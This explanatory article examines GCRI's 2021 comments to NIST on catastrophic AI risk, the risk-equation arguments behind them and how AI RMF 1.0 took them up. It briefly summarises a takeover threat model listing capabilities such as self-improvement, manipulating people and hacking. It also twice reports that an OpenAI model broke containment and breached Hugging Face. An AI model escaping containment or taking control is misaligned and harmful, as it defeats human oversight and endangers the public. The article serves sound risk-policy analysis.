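# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's comments to NIST on catastrophic AI risk

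## What was NIST writing, and when did GCRI comment?

In September 2021 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small US think tank, sent written comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that writes standards and voluntary guidance. NIST was then collecting ideas for its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a new document to help organisations that build or use artificial intelligence find and handle the harm it might do. GCRI asked NIST to cover catastrophic risks and the risks of future AI systems, as well as more ordinary ones. NIST published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023.

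The exchange repeatedly refers to risks to society and catastrophic risks. A risk to society is a risk of harm to people outside the organisation that builds or uses an AI system. For example, if an electricity company hands control of its grid to a faulty AI system and the power fails, the company loses revenue and pays for repairs. Hospitals, factories and households also lose power, and the company's accounts may show very little of the harm to them. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does extreme harm to society, and a global catastrophic risk is one where that harm is worldwide. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes its subject as events that could "significantly harm or even destroy human civilization at the global scale".

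Most risks to society fall far short of catastrophe. A biased hiring tool, for example, harms people outside the company when it wrongly rejects applicants, but that harm is not catastrophic. An agency can therefore promise to address risks to society and still leave out nearly everything GCRI was founded to study.

### The order from Congress

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Section 5301, now in title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years to work on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" and required periodic updates. NIST had to collaborate with private companies and other public bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Congress wanted methods for developing trustworthy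 AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks, as well as case studies and common definitions of properties such as explainability, safety, privacy and fairness. Congress barred NIST from using the framework to require particular technology products.

Congress left open how grave a risk the framework should deal with. The subsection on the framework does not mention catastrophes, or even society. NIST introduced the word "society" when it announced in the Federal Register (2021) that it was developing a framework to manage "risks to individuals, organizations, and society". The notice does not use the word "catastrophic". Section 5301 did not require NIST to do what GCRI asked, so GCRI was asking NIST to use discretion that the Act allowed.

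NIST planned to follow the open process it had used for its Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework, but each of those dealt with one kind of digital risk. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Response to "Request for Information"* welcomed the new initiative and called it a monumental undertaking, because Congress had in effect asked NIST for a way to manage digital risks in general. NIST also wanted the result to suit organisations of any size, in any sector, with any type of AI technology. A document that broad has limited space for any one group of specialists' concerns, and GCRI was competing for that space with everyone else who submitted comments.

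### What "voluntary" means for a company

Companies are not legally required to follow the AI RMF. Federal News Network described the framework at its release as non-binding and not specific to any industry. In its 2021 notice, NIST had promised a catalogue of outcomes and approaches that organisations could choose from, rather than uniform requirements. A company can adopt the whole framework or only the parts that fit its existing risk management. NIST also meant the framework to be neutral between legal systems, so that companies could use it under whatever rules already applied to them.

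The framework is voluntary, but it could still matter if enough organisations adopt it for others to treat it as normal practice. In the week it was published, Andrew Burt, a lawyer who co-founded the firm BNH.ai, told the technology news site Datanami that the lack of legal force was part of the framework's advantage, and added, "I think it's going to set the standard" (AIwire, 2023). This was a forecast by someone who works in the field, and it does not show what companies later did.

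Elham Tabassi, who coordinated NIST's AI work, suggested in Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021) that engagement with outside groups could lead to wider adoption once the framework was complete. The prospect of wider adoption gave NIST a reason to take comments seriously, including GCRI's, and probably also a reason to be wary of requests that many companies would find burdensome or strange.

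GCRI's comments could have only a limited effect. Even if NIST had adopted everything GCRI submitted, AI developers could have ignored the framework's guidance on catastrophic risk without penalty.

### From the request for information to version 1.0

NIST began on 29 July 2021 with a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency asks for written input before it drafts. The RFI listed twelve topics, from the greatest challenges in managing AI risks to governance questions such as the make-up of design teams, and NIST also accepted comments on anything else relevant to the framework. NIST (2021) explained when it announced the request that the work was also part of its response to an executive order on American leadership in AI. The first deadline was 19 August, but on 24 August NIST published a second notice, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021),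 which extended the comment period to 15 September.

According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency prepared a brief summary of the responses before a workshop on 19–21 October 2021. On 13 December it issued a short concept paper outlining its proposed approach. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) set out four functions for the framework (map, measure, manage and govern) and listed six questions for reviewers, the last of which was "What, if anything, is missing?" By then NIST was already referring to "catastrophic risks to society", three months after GCRI had asked it to consider them explicitly.

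NIST released the first full draft on 17 March 2022, held a second workshop at the end of March, and took comments until 29 April. It released the second draft on 18 August 2022 (NIST 2025) and held a third workshop on 18–19 October. Version 1.0 came out on 26 January 2023, with a playbook that suggests ways to use it.

Tabassi had told Nextgov that version 1.0 could appear by the end of 2022. NIST moved the target to early 2023 in the concept paper and met it, publishing the framework less than four weeks after the Act's two-year period ended. The Act required the director only to "work to develop" a framework within that period, not to publish one.

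The timing matters for judging GCRI's part because the RFI came before NIST had written any of the framework. Respondents were commenting on a plan and a list of intended attributes, so they could influence the outline but not comment on particular wording. NIST later published a concept paper and two full drafts, and other commenters could ask for additions or cuts at each stage.

### GCRI and Seth Baum

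Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main academic and professional society for the study of risk. GCRI is a nonprofit that calls itself nonpartisan. It tries to connect scholarship on extreme risks with the people in government and industry who might act on it. Its subjects have included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts.

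The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is very small. Its *2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives an annual budget of approximately $400,000 and names only a handful of staff. For comparison, Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work under section 5301 in the 2021 fiscal year alone, though an authorisation only sets a ceiling and does not provide the money. GCRI's research that year was almost entirely about AI, because of funding from Gordon Irlam, and produced nine publications, including a study of how companies that build AI could govern it in the public interest.

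NIST's response form lists Baum, GCRI's Executive Director, as the responder for each of GCRI's comments. At the time, he was in an expert group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that was writing a recommended practice for how organisations govern AI. GCRI's stated aim there was also to have the standard deal properly with catastrophic risks.

### Which rounds GCRI answered

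GCRI's submission, dated 14 September 2021, is number 46 of the 106 responses in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which are numbered in alphabetical order. GCRI wrote one day before the extended deadline and almost four weeks after the original deadline of 19 August. About two thirds of the responses are dated after 19 August. NIST had warned in July that it might not consider late submissions, so without the extension it might not have considered GCRI's comments.

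The other respondents included Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind, NASA and the technology arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. A few had interests close to GCRI's, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also works on extreme risks.

GCRI entered four comments in NIST's four-page template. Three are general comments about risks to society, unlikely but severe events, and continuous updating. The fourth addresses the first of NIST's twelve topics, the challenges of managing AI risk. GCRI left the other eleven blank.

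GCRI's name does not appear among the entries in NIST's lists of comments on the two full drafts. *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has roughly 90 entries, and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has about 75.

| Consultation round | Entries on NIST's list | GCRI |
|---|---|---|
| RFI, July to September 2021 | 106 | Number 46, dated 14 September 2021 |
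| Concept paper, December 2021 to January 2022 | No list known | No comment known |
| First draft, March to April 2022 | About 90 | Not named |
| Second draft, from August 2022 | About 75 | Not named |

Two entries on the first-draft list are anonymous, so GCRI could have submitted one of them. But it would be odd for GCRI to comment anonymously after signing its first submission, and it was fairly common for organisations to drop out between rounds. The Future of Life Institute, for example, is on the lists for the RFI and the first draft but not the second draft.

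It is harder to establish whether GCRI commented on the concept paper. NIST (2021) asked for feedback by email by 25 January 2022, and its account of the framework's development does not name those who replied. Some organisations published their replies on their own websites. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) is dated the day of the deadline, and CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* comes from researchers at the University of Cambridge. No similar reply from GCRI has been found.

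GCRI's annual reports do not settle whether it replied to the paper of 13 December. The 2021 report treats December 2021 as still to come, so it is too early to record a reply. It also omits the September submission, which GCRI certainly sent, so a comment's absence from an annual report is weak evidence that GCRI never made it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) offers somewhat stronger evidence that GCRI did not reply. It records GCRI's response to a different request for information, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about the national plan for AI research, and it discusses the NIST framework in the same list without reporting a GCRI comment on it.

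NIST's totals also leave some room for doubt. When it released version 1.0, NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on draft versions, from more than 240 organisations. The lists for the two drafts together hold about 165 entries, and adding the 106 responses to the RFI still leaves the sum well short of 400. Replies to the concept paper may account for part of the gap. NIST also took advice outside the formal rounds. On the engagement page of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency reports that it encouraged direct input "either formally or informally". Comments made by telephone or at a workshop would not appear on any of the lists.

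GCRI probably commented once under its own name and then left the later rounds to others. In its 2021 report, it said it planned to stay involved with NIST "to see our work through to the end". By 2022, it said it was supporting a joint effort by several organisations, which Barrett, its Director of Research, led from a fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers from Berkeley are on NIST's lists for the RFI and for both drafts, and UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) is dated 28 September 2022, a year and two weeks after GCRI's submission.

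## What did GCRI ask for, and does its reasoning hold?

GCRI began by thanking NIST for mentioning risks to society. In the first of the four comments, Baum asked the agency to put those risks "front and center" in the framework, arguing that AI already did society significant harm and that its effects would very likely grow as the technology improved.

GCRI also asked for "explicit consideration of catastrophic risks" and named three possible sources of catastrophe. Organisations could use AI where failure could do great harm, such as in critical infrastructure. The most advanced systems could be dangerous in themselves, and GCRI gave the example of foundation models, which are broadly capable models that people can adapt to many uses. People could also deliberately misuse AI. Listing these sources separately makes sense because a company that checks for one can miss the others. A fairly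 simple program could cause a disaster if it controls a power grid, and a very capable model could be dangerous even if its developer never meant it for high-stakes work.

In the same comment, GCRI warned that a framework based on a "static snapshot" of AI risks would miss new ones, including more extreme catastrophes from later systems. It added that AI already in use can have effects much later, such as long-term environmental change.

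GCRI supported the first comment with two references, on malicious uses of AI and on foundation models. It did not estimate how likely any catastrophe was or say how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic. Definitions used since then vary widely. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Experts in an MIT survey used a threshold of one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about the death of more than 10% of the world's population. A company that agreed to consider catastrophic risks would have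 very different work to do under each definition.

Some critics think that extreme scenarios distract from the harm AI already does. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, discussed this complaint about one such scenario, AI systems taking control of the world from humans. Baum agreed that present harms such as bias and misinformation deserve attention, but saw no reason to ignore the larger danger. Even if experts agree that a catastrophe is very unlikely, it can be worth studying, because the experts could be wrong. This is a good argument for studying catastrophic risks, but it is less useful for deciding how much of a short, general document they should take up.

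### The risk equation

GCRI's second comment proposed a way to compare unlikely disasters with everyday problems. Baum did not want organisations to plan only for the scenarios that seemed most likely, and suggested the formula Risk = Probability × Consequence, which engineers, businesses and public health specialists often use. Probability is the chance that an event happens within a stated period, and consequence is the harm it would do. An unlikely event can then rank high if it would do enough harm. GCRI wanted consequence to include harm to society as well as to the organisation.

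A made-up example of an electricity company with AI on its grid shows why that last request matters. Event A is a small fault with a 10% annual chance of happening. It would cost the company $5 million and harm nobody else. Event B is a long regional blackout with a 0.1% annual chance. It would do $10 billion of harm to society, of which the company would bear $200 million.

| | Event A | Event B |
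|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Loss to the company | $5 million | $200 million |
| Loss to society, including the company | $5 million | $10 billion |
| R, counting the company's losses | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |
| R, counting society's losses | $0.5 million | $10 million |

The company should worry more about A if it counts only its own losses, but B scores 20 times as high as A if it counts everyone's losses.

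A company could apply R = P × C honestly and still rank the blackout (B) below A if it counted only its own losses. B would then outrank A only if its yearly chance were above 1 in 400. Counting society's losses lowers that threshold to 1 in 20,000.

Including society's losses is "conceptually straightforward", as GCRI said, but putting a figure on them is harder. A long blackout can kill people, so to get a single value for C, the company must decide how many dollars a death is worth, and GCRI gave no advice on this.

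### What a single number hides

R = P × C gives an average, which for rare events is unlike anything that actually happens. Event B scores $10 million a year, but it costs society nothing in almost every year and $10 billion in a year when it happens. A fault that cost society exactly $10 million every year would get the same score, although people could budget for that fault but not easily for the blackout. Over a century, A would happen about ten times on average, while B would have slightly less than a 10% chance of happening at all.

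Risk analysts had a fuller description long before 2021. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets", each giving what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An assessor who keeps all three can see how A and B differ. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes, or the chance of each level of harm. MIT FutureTech used a simple version of this in its survey. For each of 24 AI risks, it asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A company could do the same for its own systems.

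GCRI offered the formula only as "one simple approach", so these alternatives are compatible with its request and could even strengthen it. Many people would pay more than $10 million a year to remove a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, because ruin is harder to recover from than a series of small losses. For these people, R = P × C gives catastrophes too little weight.

The formula can give too much weight to the most extreme events, though. If Event B did $10 trillion of harm, it would outrank A at any yearly chance above 1 in 20 million. If it killed everyone, almost any chance above zero would put it first, and the same would be true of any other imaginable event that killed everyone. The company would then be ranking its risks by probabilities that nobody can check.

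### Estimating events that have never happened

Even the probability of the $10 billion blackout would be hard to check. Suppose power companies have run 100 similar AI systems for ten years without such a blackout. The chance of such a record would be 37% if each system's true annual risk were 1 in 1,000, and 98% if it were 1 in 50,000. The record therefore favours the lower figure but is far from ruling out the higher one. At 1 in 50,000, the blackout scores only $0.2 million and drops below Event A. To rule out an annual risk of 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence, the companies would need about 60,000 system-years without a blackout. They would replace the software many times before then, and it is unclear how well one version's record predicts the next one's.

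Some critics go further and reject probability estimates for the most extreme AI risks altogether. Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of similar past events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that human extinction from AI has no suitable reference class because animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people are all too different.

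Recent expert surveys give this objection some support. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. The MIT panel gave 18 of its 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Much of that gap probably comes from the definitions, since the first survey's threshold was 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, and MIT's was one million deaths. But even within the first survey, the estimate is about twelve times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress.

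GCRI anticipated much of this in its fourth comment. Baum wrote that many AI developers would not be well equipped to estimate the probability or consequences of rare and novel events, and that they might do better to assess the specific factors that make an event more likely or more harmful. GCRI acknowledged that experts might not agree on how those factors affect risk, and suggested that NIST do research to fill some of the gaps, using risk models from AI safety where appropriate. GCRI's founders had already built a model of this kind, which *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presented as a tool for risk and decision analysis.

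For the electricity company, the factors might include whether the AI system can cut power without human approval, whether staff can override it quickly, and whether neighbouring grids run the same software, all of which the company can find out. This approach also has good precedent. Quantitative risk assessment often relies mainly on indirect evidence for unlikely but severe events, according to the UCLA Garrick Institute's *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment*. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke nuclear accidents down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each.

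Baum's 2024 paper shows how far the approach can go with AI. Baum took seven characteristics from earlier work on AI takeover. Six are abilities: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. The seventh is having dangerous goals. Baum then wrote a partial equation for the risk:

R = P<sub>T</sub>(C1…C6) × P<sub>K</sub>(C7)

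C1 to C7 are the seven characteristics, not consequences. P<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the AI system is able to take over, which depends on the six abilities. P<sub>K</sub> is the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results. R is therefore a probability, and an assessor would still have to multiply it by the harm to get risk as GCRI defines it, R = P × C.

Baum compared the language models of the time with this list and found that they fell well short of what takeover might require. For future models, Baum said only that the probability of catastrophe was "nontrivial (but not readily quantified)". GCRI's director therefore got a useful list of things to watch from applying the factor method to the most extreme AI risk, but no value for P. Baum's other work makes this less surprising. On a personal website, Baum (2026) summarises a 2020 paper as finding that the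 best methods for quantifying existential risk are also the hardest to carry out.

One difficulty is that the factors affect each other. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a 1 in 10 chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. If one cause tends to produce all of them together, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Jackson and colleagues found that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that modellers can rarely justify the assumption. The number of pairs to consider also rises quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

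Assessors can also leave factors out. Garrick, Kaplan's co-author, considered incompleteness the leading criticism of quantitative risk analysis, even for nuclear power plants, which analysts have studied for decades. The problem is probably worse for AI systems with a very wide range of uses.

Companies can't always get the missing number from an expert, either. GCRI pointed NIST to the literature on eliciting expert judgement, including two books by the risk analyst M. Granger Morgan. But Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* discusses topics on which no experts know enough to make informed predictions. Baum later warned that the probability of AI takeover may be one of these topics, and that some surveys of experts may not be worth conducting.

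The research gap was still open five years after GCRI pointed it out. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. The methods they compared break risks into parts, much as GCRI suggested. One estimates the probability of each step in a scenario such as a cyberattack, and another uses a network to show how factors depend on each other. The researchers also found that building a model can help before anyone adds numbers, because it makes assumptions clear and shows where evidence is missing.

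GCRI's fourth comment therefore answers only part of the objection. Looking at factors is better than guessing a probability directly, but it will often fail to separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 50,000. The company does not always need an exact figure, though. The blackout ranks first at both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the company only needs to judge whether its chance could reasonably be above 1 in 20,000. If the company studies the factors and still cannot rule that out, it has good reason to work on preventing the blackout. GCRI did not suggest using the formula this way, but doing so would have made its second and fourth comments fit together better.

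### Repeating the analysis

In its third comment, GCRI asked for risk analyses at several stages of an AI system's lifecycle, from conception to final use. NIST had already promised to update the framework regularly. Baum welcomed this but also wanted the risk analyses updated at key stages and periodically, "e.g., at least annually", or when new information became available.

This is probably the easiest of GCRI's requests to defend, as Baum's own work shows. In 2024 Baum judged that language models were useful tools for human hackers but would need further capabilities to carry out cyber operations on their own. In July 2026 Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A company still relying on the 2024 hacking assessment would have been badly out of date. Baum still considered an imminent takeover unlikely that month, though with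 "some worrying uncertainty", and the incident does not show that one is close.

A year is a long time between analyses for developers of the most advanced systems, so GCRI's request for updates when new information appears may matter more than the annual minimum. A full analysis every year could be wasted effort for a small company with a simple scheduling tool. GCRI did not say how the work should vary with the stakes.

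### Why would a company count other people's losses?

Under GCRI's method, the electricity company should count $10 billion of harm, even though it would bear only $200 million. In its submission, GCRI does not explain why a company would do this when the framework is voluntary.

Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) discussed the problem in UC Berkeley's submission to NIST, suggesting that NIST remind companies that their own reputations could suffer if the public came to associate their AI projects with harm to society. NIST's Privacy Framework, also voluntary, already made a similar appeal. They also cited a 2021 report by L.A. Yeung, which argued that this might not be enough for AI, because AI systems can cause physical harm or violate fundamental values. Yeung wanted NIST to include "more stringent elements" than it had in the Privacy Framework.

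At a 0.1% yearly chance, the blackout in the example would have to cost the company more than $500 million to outrank the small fault on the company's own losses. Damage to its reputation would have to add over $300 million to the $200 million it already expects to lose. That could happen, but a company with few competitors might lose very little business. A law that made the company pay for more than 5% of the total harm would have the same effect more reliably.

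Such a law works less well for larger catastrophes. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so damage beyond that amount adds nothing to its own losses. And after a global catastrophe, there might be no court to make it pay. For these risks, rules that apply before harm occurs are more promising. Barrett and colleagues suggested that NIST coordinate its guidance with other policy tools, which could include structured audits and certification before companies deploy AI in high-risk settings.

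This seriously limits what GCRI's proposal could achieve, but it is a poor reason to reject the proposal. NIST had no power to make the framework binding, and companies that already wanted to avoid harming the public would still benefit from a method for deciding what to count.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since created binding duties for developers of advanced AI models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but only for developers. An electricity company that uses AI but doesn't develop it would not have to consider how a blackout would harm its customers under either law. President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that set up a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI, but that framework is also voluntary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

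## What did AI RMF 1.0 adopt, and does it still stand?

In version 1.0 of the framework, NIST accepted the broad outline of GCRI's comments but left out most of the detail. The framework mentions catastrophic risks once, in a sentence that goes further than anything GCRI asked for.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. In the first, NIST explains how organisations should think about AI risk. In the second, it lists 72 outcomes for them to work towards, under the four functions of govern, map, measure and manage. Each outcome has a label, such as MAP 5.1. The table below compares GCRI's requests with the closest wording in either part.

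| GCRI's request | Closest wording in AI RMF 1.0 | Section | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover risks to society | Harm can affect "individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment, and the planet" | 1.1 | Adopted |
| Consider catastrophic risks explicitly | Where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" | 1.2.3 | Partly adopted |
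| Consider future risks | "designed to address new risks as they emerge" | 1.1 | Partly adopted |
| Define risk as probability × consequence | A "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences | 1.1 | Partly adopted |
| Count consequences to society in that measure | Negative impact includes harm to society | 1.1, MAP 5 | Adopted |
| Analyse risks at several lifecycle stages | "continuous, timely, and performed throughout the AI system lifecycle" | 5 | Adopted |
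| Update the analyses at least annually | Organisations plan periodic reviews, "including determining the frequency" | GOVERN 1.5 | Partly adopted |
| Do research on estimating rare events | No such research; organisations consider ways to track risks that are "difficult to assess" | MEASURE 3.2 | Absent |

### Harm to society

NIST included harm to society in the framework. A figure of example harms covers people, organisations and ecosystems, and several of the 72 outcomes also address effects on society. Under MAP 1.1, for instance, an organisation should record how its system might affect society and the planet. If the electricity company with AI on its grid followed the framework, it would count the $10 billion that a long blackout would cost society as well as its own $200 million loss.

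It is less clear how much attention the blackout should get. In section 1.2.3, NIST suggests a lower initial priority for AI systems that interact only with other computer systems and learn from non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. A grid controller trained on sensor readings could easily fit that description. But NIST adds that these systems can still have "downstream safety or social implications", and it suggests a higher priority for systems whose outputs affect people indirectly, as a grid controller's do. The company could defend either a lower or a higher priority. NIST was probably thinking more about privacy and discrimination than about infrastructure failures.

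A company can also respond to a high-priority risk in ways that leave society no safer. MANAGE 1.3 lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting the risk as options. If the electricity company insured itself against its $200 million loss, it would transfer that loss to the insurer, but hospitals and factories would still lose power. NIST does not discuss when a company may reasonably accept a risk that falls mostly on other people.

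GCRI did not explain why a company would count other people's losses. NIST appeals to social responsibility, as defined by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but concedes in section 1.2.4 that the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives".

### Almost the risk equation

NIST's definition of risk is close to GCRI's formula, R = P × C, but looser. It combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, but NIST does not tell organisations to multiply the two or to state the period that the probability covers. The definition draws on an ISO standard for risk management and a US government circular.

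This can change which risk ranks first. Suppose the electricity company rates likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. The small fault, Event A, might get 4 for likelihood and 2 for harm, for a total score of 8. The blackout, Event B, might get 1 for likelihood and 5 for harm, for a total score of 5. Event A now ranks first, although Event B's expected cost to society is 20 times as high. The scale understates the blackout's harm, because the blackout's harm score is only two and a half times the fault's, while its $10 billion cost is 2,000 times the fault's $5 million.

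This company has followed NIST's definition and counted harm to society, but it still lacks the sensitivity to unlikely disasters that GCRI wanted. NIST mentions low-probability risks in its executive summary, but only as one kind of risk that AI can pose.

MANAGE 1.2 could lower the blackout's priority further. It recommends prioritising risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". That is sensible for everyday problems, but companies are likely to have few tested methods for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

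### The instruction to stop

In the sentence on catastrophic risk, NIST says that development and deployment of AI systems with "unacceptable negative risk levels" should stop safely "until risks can be sufficiently managed". It gives three examples of when a system has reached that level: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

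GCRI had not asked for a rule about stopping work. NIST's sentence covers development as well as deployment, so a company should stop building a dangerous system even if no customer is using it yet. The rule is also stricter about catastrophes than about lesser harms, because a catastrophic risk only has to be present, while significant impacts have to be imminent.

Taken literally, this would rule out many uses of AI. If a blackout counts as a catastrophe, for example, the company could never use AI to control the grid, because the risk is present whether the annual chance of a blackout is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50,000. NIST almost certainly didn't mean this, because it warns in the same section that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. There must be some probability below which work can continue, but NIST does not give one.

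NIST says in section 1.2.2 that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. Where no existing rule or guideline sets a limit, organisations should define a reasonable one, and under MAP 1.5 they should document it. Suppose two power companies use the same AI system, which has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing the blackout. If one sets its limit at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000, the first can keep using the system and the second has to stop. Both could say they were following the framework, unless someone showed that one of the limits was unreasonable.

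NIST does not define "catastrophic" either. The $10 billion blackout exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 but not the $100 billion threshold in the MIT survey, so a company that wanted to keep its system running could choose the survey's definition.

Stopping might also make things worse. If human operators had a 1 in 500 annual chance of causing the same blackout, replacing the AI with them would double the risk. NIST recognises elsewhere that AI systems that replace human work need a human baseline for comparison, and in MANAGE 2.1 it asks organisations to consider alternatives without AI, but the sentence on stopping mentions neither comparison. It does require a safe stop, which matters for a power grid because suddenly shutting down the AI could itself cut the power.

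The company also decides when it has managed the risk well enough to start again. MEASURE 1.3 recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, so a company can follow this advice without any outside check.

A company could easily miss the sentence, because it is in the first part of the framework and none of the 72 outcomes contains the word "catastrophic". The closest outcome is probably MANAGE 1.1, under which organisations decide whether development or deployment should proceed. Under MANAGE 2.4, they should have ways to switch off systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use, but the first clear sign of a catastrophic fault could be the catastrophe itself. MEASURE 2.6 is more useful because organisations are meant to show that a system is safe to deploy and that the remaining risk is within their tolerance,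 though this again depends on the limit each organisation has chosen.

### Future systems and rare events

Version 1.0 covers GCRI's three possible sources of catastrophe unevenly. It does not mention critical infrastructure or use the term "foundation model". In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST notes that it is harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail. The section on security briefly mentions misuse.

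NIST did better on GCRI's complaint about a "static snapshot" of AI risks. It warns that training data can go out of date, that systems may behave differently in the real world than in a laboratory, and that a risk may be latent at first and grow as the system changes. In MEASURE 3.1, it asks organisations to keep identifying and tracking unanticipated and emergent risks. These passages mostly concern systems that a company is already building or using.

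The framework offers much less guidance on more dangerous systems that might come later. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. A developer with this worry would find little practical help in version 1.0. Its instruction to stop applies when an AI system presents a catastrophic risk, and it is unclear whether that includes a risk from the system's successors.

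NIST acknowledges that AI risks are hard to measure, and says in section 1.2.1 that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. This is useful for catastrophes that have never happened, because a company following the advice cannot treat missing data as evidence of safety. Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations should also document the risks they cannot measure.

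MAP 5.1 is less helpful for these risks. Organizations following it estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact based on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback "or other data". Much of this is evidence of past events, which is scarce when the events are rare. A company could count GCRI's suggested risk factors as "other data", but NIST does not explain how to use them.

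The framework does not commit NIST to the research on rare events that GCRI thought could be valuable. NIST left its research priorities to a separate roadmap, which it describes as a companion to the framework.

NIST also let organisations decide how often to review their risk management, so a company could choose every five years and still meet GOVERN 1.5. NIST expects to review the framework itself on a similar timescale, by 2028, with formal input from the AI community. It planned to update the accompanying playbook more often and consider comments on it twice a year. The 2028 date does not conflict with GCRI's annual minimum, which was for risk analyses of AI systems, but five years is a long time for general guidance on AI to go without a full review.

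### Profiles and outside guidance

NIST designed the framework so that later profiles could add detail for a particular technology or sector. On 26 July 2024 it released the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which covers AI that produces text, images and other content. The profile lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That risk is much closer to the catastrophic misuse that concerned GCRI than anything in version 1.0.

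But NIST limited the profile to risks that already had some evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, asked NIST to add misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the profile's twelve risks do not include it.

NIST's limit is defensible because companies can do more about a problem they can observe and test. However, it excludes much of what GCRI meant by future risks, because a system that does not exist yet has no track record. More risks might fall within the limit today than in 2024. For example, the OpenAI model that broke containment in July 2026 gave NIST a real incident to consider.

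Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including GCRI co-founder Tony Barrett, wrote more detailed guidance of their own. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) addresses the advanced systems that AI RMF 1.0 barely covers. This edition, version 1.1, is the first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. The guidance asks developers to set limits for unacceptable risks as part of MAP 1.5, which would help specify when the framework's instruction to stop applies.

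The Berkeley team, whose own profile is not binding, did not think voluntary guidance was enough. In Tech Policy Press, they called for mandatory standards for developers of general-purpose AI and foundation models, including criteria for unacceptable risk. They also wanted regulators to have enough authority and resources to enforce these standards.

On 7 April 2026, four and a half years after GCRI's submission, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will point operators, such as electricity companies, to specific practices for managing risk. The note is only an early step towards that profile.

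### Revision since 2025

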